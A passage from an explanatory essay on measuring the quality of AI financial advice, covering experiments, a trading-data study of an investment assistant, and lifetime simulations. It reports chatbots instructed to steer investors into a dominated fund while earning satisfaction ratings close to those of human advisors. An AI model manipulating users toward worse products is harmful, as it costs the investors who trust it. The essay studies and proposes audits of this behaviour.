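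Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt a company to audit its advisor. But the chatbot that steered people into the worse fund scored 3.75, which doesn't look unusually low. Participants who acted as advisors averaged 3.55, although about half of them were promoting the better fund. A company that compared these advisors by satisfaction alone would have preferred the chatbot.

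The gap between 4.08 and 3.75 may also come mostly from more investors rejecting the advice when it was bad. About 87% of investors followed the neutral chatbot when it promoted the better fund, and 66% did when it promoted the worse one. Suppose that in both cases those who followed the advice gave an average rating of 4.28 and those who didn't gave 2.75. The overall averages would then be about 4.08 and 3.75, as reported, even though the investors who were misled were as satisfied as those who were helped. Publishing separate ratings for investors who followed the advice and those who didn't would show whether this happened.

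Counting how many people follow the advice, as ShiJianBench's influence score does, would give the chatbot a higher score for selling the worse fund to 66% of them. Behaviour is informative in this experiment only because the researchers knew which fund was better, and most financial decisions don't have a dominated option. The flat buyer, for example, is choosing between shares and a savings account. Shares would leave her with more money in most years, and comparing fees can't show that shares are wrong for her.

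### From conversations to purchases

The chatbots in the fund experiment followed a researcher's instructions. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) examines what happens when people use a commercial assistant with their own money. It uses data from Mezzi, a wealth management platform for US investors that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Baldinger, a doctoral student at New York University, could link each investor's questions and the assistant's answers to that person's later trades. She had worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and reports no financial interest in the company.

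Baldinger used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares investors who start using an AI assistant at different times. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, since people who try an assistant may invest differently anyway. Suppose an investor who starts in March puts 30% of her new purchases into index funds before March and 40% afterwards. Over the same months, investors who haven't started yet go from 30% to 32%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced everybody, such as a fall in technology shares.

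Using this design, Baldinger estimates that the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta (2026) writes in *Your Portfolio on AI* that this figure refers to new purchases and is about 23% of the level before adoption, so the starting level was about 33%. Gupta, who supervised the research and so is not neutral, adds that the increase appeared in the first month and was still there nine months later.

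The assistant wasn't just agreeing with its users. Users asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their questions, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. A user who hoped to hear that her favourite share was a bargain may have found this irritating, which would have lowered any satisfaction score she gave the advisor.

### Measuring a better portfolio without waiting for the market

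To judge whether the new purchases helped, Baldinger used return loss, the expected return that an investor gives up by being poorly diversified, at the level of risk she has chosen. In its usual form, the calculation compares her portfolio with a mix of cash and a diversified fund that is equally risky:

return loss = expected return of the equally risky mix − expected return of her portfolio

Suppose a diversified fund has a volatility of 20% and an expected return 5 percentage points above cash. An investor holds half her money in cash and half in a few shares, which have the same expected return as the fund but a volatility of 32%. Her portfolio has a volatility of 16% and an expected return 2.5 points above cash. With 80% in the fund and 20% in cash, she would have the same volatility but an expected return 4 points above cash. Her return loss is the difference of 1.5 points a year,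 or 150 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

Baldinger found that using the assistant reduced return loss by 43 basis points on average and by 101 for the less diversified portfolios. On $100,000, that is an expected gain of $430 or $1,010 a year. Investors would have trouble noticing such a gain and crediting the advisor for it. An advantage of 0.43 points would take more than 2,000 years to stand out from market noise, by the same arithmetic that gave 400 years for a one-point advantage.

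Return loss avoids that wait because it uses expected rather than actual returns, but someone has to estimate those expected returns. If the calculation assumes that no investor can pick shares that beat the market after adjusting for risk, it will count a skilled stock-picker's portfolio as a mistake. Most people can't pick such shares, so the assumption is reasonable for an average over many investors but less reliable for any one investor.

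Return loss also takes the investor's level of risk as given. If the flat buyer moved her deposit from three technology shares into an index fund, her return loss would fall, but she could still lose the deposit. The 43 basis points are evidence that the assistant improved diversification, but not that it gave people the right amount of risk.

### Did the assistant cause the change?

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the assistant, people who started using it would have followed the same trend as those who hadn't started yet. Gupta reports that the two groups' purchases showed no sign of diverging before adoption, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a sudden decision to invest. Someone who decides to sort out her finances might start using the assistant and buy her first index fund in the same week, but she might have bought the fund anyway.

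Mezzi provided a second test when it rewrote the assistant's system prompt in December 2025 to encourage recommendations of specific funds and shares, then reversed the change in January. The share of answers that recommended a purchase rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. Gupta reports that the funds' share of purchases rose by 8 points while the new prompt was in use and fell by 8 points afterwards. Investors didn't choose when the prompt changed, so a sudden resolution to invest better can't easily explain this pattern. Some of it could be seasonal, because many Americans sell losing shares for tax reasons in December and make retirement contributions around the new year. A comparison with investors who weren't using the assistant in those weeks would help separate the prompt's effect from seasonal changes.

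Gupta also reports that, within ten trading days, investors acted on 36% of the answers containing a buy recommendation. This figure is harder to interpret because some investors would have made the purchase anyway. For example, people who ask which index fund to buy are usually already leaning towards buying one.

The results come from one platform whose customers chose to link their accounts and ask an AI about them. These customers may be more organized than most investors, or more willing to take a computer's advice. People who ask a general chatbot about shares without showing it their portfolio could react quite differently. Gupta writes that investors were more likely to act on answers that discussed their holdings, while other personal details made no detectable difference.

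### Good and bad results from the same influence

Baldinger's encouraging findings are consistent with the fund experiment's alarming ones, because in both cases people tended to buy what the AI recommended. Mezzi's assistant mostly recommended diversified funds, while the harmful chatbots in the experiment had instructions to promote a dominated fund. Instructions that favoured the better fund produced a large improvement. Mezzi's change of prompt shows how easily a company can alter its customers' purchases, and a company that earned more from expensive funds could write a prompt that promotes them.

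Users' questions can matter as much as the company's instructions. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected stock recommendations from several models every day. The models recommended undiversified portfolios, mainly of companies getting a lot of media attention, and the portfolios didn't earn significantly more than comparable shares. A model that steers one user into an index fund might therefore give a list of fashionable shares to another user who asks for shares.

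Carlin and colleagues collected each recommendation before anyone knew how it would turn out. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* instead used historical returns to compare the models' portfolios with professional ones. Such a backtest takes minutes, but a model's training data may show which companies did well in those years, so its portfolio can look skilful because of hindsight. Collecting recommendations in advance solves this problem, but researchers then have to wait for the results.

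### Sixty-eight years of simulated advice

Even nine months of trading records can't show whether advice would leave someone with enough money at 80. Choukhmane and colleagues could study this because their simulation covers whole lives. Ordinary Americans wrote the requests it uses, which were often vague. Descriptions of the person's finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount.

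The simulation follows 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks a request written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's.
2. GPT-5.2 answers in no more than 200 words.
3. A smaller model converts the answer into dollar amounts for spending, bonds, diversified stock funds, individual shares and other risky assets such as cryptocurrency.
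4. The simulation draws that year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random. The results become the starting point for the next year.

In one example, a 26-year-old earning $68,810 with $24,380 saved asks how to go out more without sacrificing those savings. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. The smaller model turns this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, including $12,445 in stock funds.

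Choukhmane and colleagues compare the results with an optimal plan for the same people and the same luck. The plan maximizes lifetime utility, a measure of how much good a person gets from spending. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so a given total does less good when spending is uneven. If utility is the logarithm of spending, a person who spends $60,000 one year and $20,000 the next is only as well off as someone who spends about $34,600 in both, even though the first person averages $40,000.

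This comparison catches mistakes that sound sensible in a conversation. For example, GPT-5.2 advised cutting spending sharply after a job loss, and a client might well rate that advice highly. GPT-5.2 also made two mistakes that no single reply would reveal. It let portfolios drift with the market instead of bringing them back to their intended mix, and it recommended spending too little in retirement.

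The plan is optimal only under the model's assumptions that everyone retires at 65, nobody can borrow, and utility comes from spending. A retiree who holds back money for her children, or in case she needs nursing care, may look badly advised even though she is doing what she wants. The simulated people also follow every recommendation for 68 years, whereas Mezzi's customers acted on about a third. Choukhmane told Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, that the field lacks clear benchmarks for how advice should vary between people.

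### Ordinary requests and academic ones

Choukhmane and colleagues then replaced the respondents' requests with a structured "academic" prompt. The prompt included all the relevant facts about the person, assumptions about returns, taxes and Social Security, and an instruction to act as a professional trained in portfolio theory and life cycle planning. Spending became smoother and the model relied less on rules of thumb, but it didn't rebalance portfolios more actively.

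Some of the faults in the ordinary advice therefore came from facts that people had left out. A company could reduce them by having its advisor ask for the missing facts, which is better than expecting clients to write academic prompts. But the academic prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the added facts alone helped. The prompt also told the model to use life cycle planning, which partly revealed the standard for scoring its advice, life cycle theory.

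### Differences too small to notice in a conversation

The researchers also ran the simulation with requests from different groups of people. The groups' wealth at retirement differed by 4% to 5% in the March 2026 version of the paper, and their wealth at age 60 differed by about 4% to 6% in the July version. Vereckey reports that women and people with low financial literacy each had about $50,000 less, while people who hadn't previously used AI for financial advice had almost $100,000 less.

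Small differences in advice can produce gaps of this size. If shares return 5 percentage points a year more than bonds, a client who holds an extra 5% of her money in shares instead of bonds earns about a quarter of a point more each year. After 20 years, she has about 5% more money. She wouldn't notice such a difference in advice from her own conversation, and she can't compare it with other clients' conversations.

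About two-thirds of the gender gap in recommended stock funds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest came from the gender label on otherwise identical requests. Race labels made almost no difference.

Advice that leaves a client with less wealth isn't always worse. A cautious person who receives a cautious portfolio will usually end up with less, and she may prefer it that way. The third of the shortfall that comes from the label is harder to defend. Choukhmane suggested to Vereckey that the model might be making reasonable inferences about how women's preferences or circumstances differ, in which case it should tell the client what it has assumed.

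### Could a company do this routinely?

The fund choice test is cheap enough to repeat for every new version of an advisor. A company would need about 375 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct choices from 64% to 54%. Paying each person the experiment's average of £4.46 would cost about £3,300, plus recruitment fees. The typical participant in the experiment finished in 14 minutes.

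A company can check the recommendations for even less by giving the advisor hundreds of pairs of funds, some including a dominated fund, and counting its mistakes. The check should use the same instructions as customers' conversations, since GPT-5 mini scored 99% without the instruction that made it harmful. Greubel and colleagues also propose a permanent screen that bars a firm from recommending a dominated product unless it documents something about the client that reverses the ranking. They think satisfaction ratings should supplement these product comparisons, not replace them.

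Trading records take longer to collect and raise harder problems. Baldinger's study appeared two years after Mezzi launched its assistant, though a company with its own records could work faster. The company could give a new version to a random half of its clients and compare the two groups' purchases a month later. Random assignment would remove most of the doubt about whether clients who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. Both versions would first have to pass suitability checks, because clients would be investing real money. The company would also have to decide beforehand which purchases count as improvements.

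Some useful outcomes are simple to define, such as the fees a client pays for the same market exposure, or whether she still has an emergency fund. For the flat buyer, a platform that can read her accounts could check after a month whether the £40,000 is still in savings. The platform would need a record of her deadline, and if she had moved the money, she might have ignored good advice. But the company would know about the move eleven months before she needs the money.
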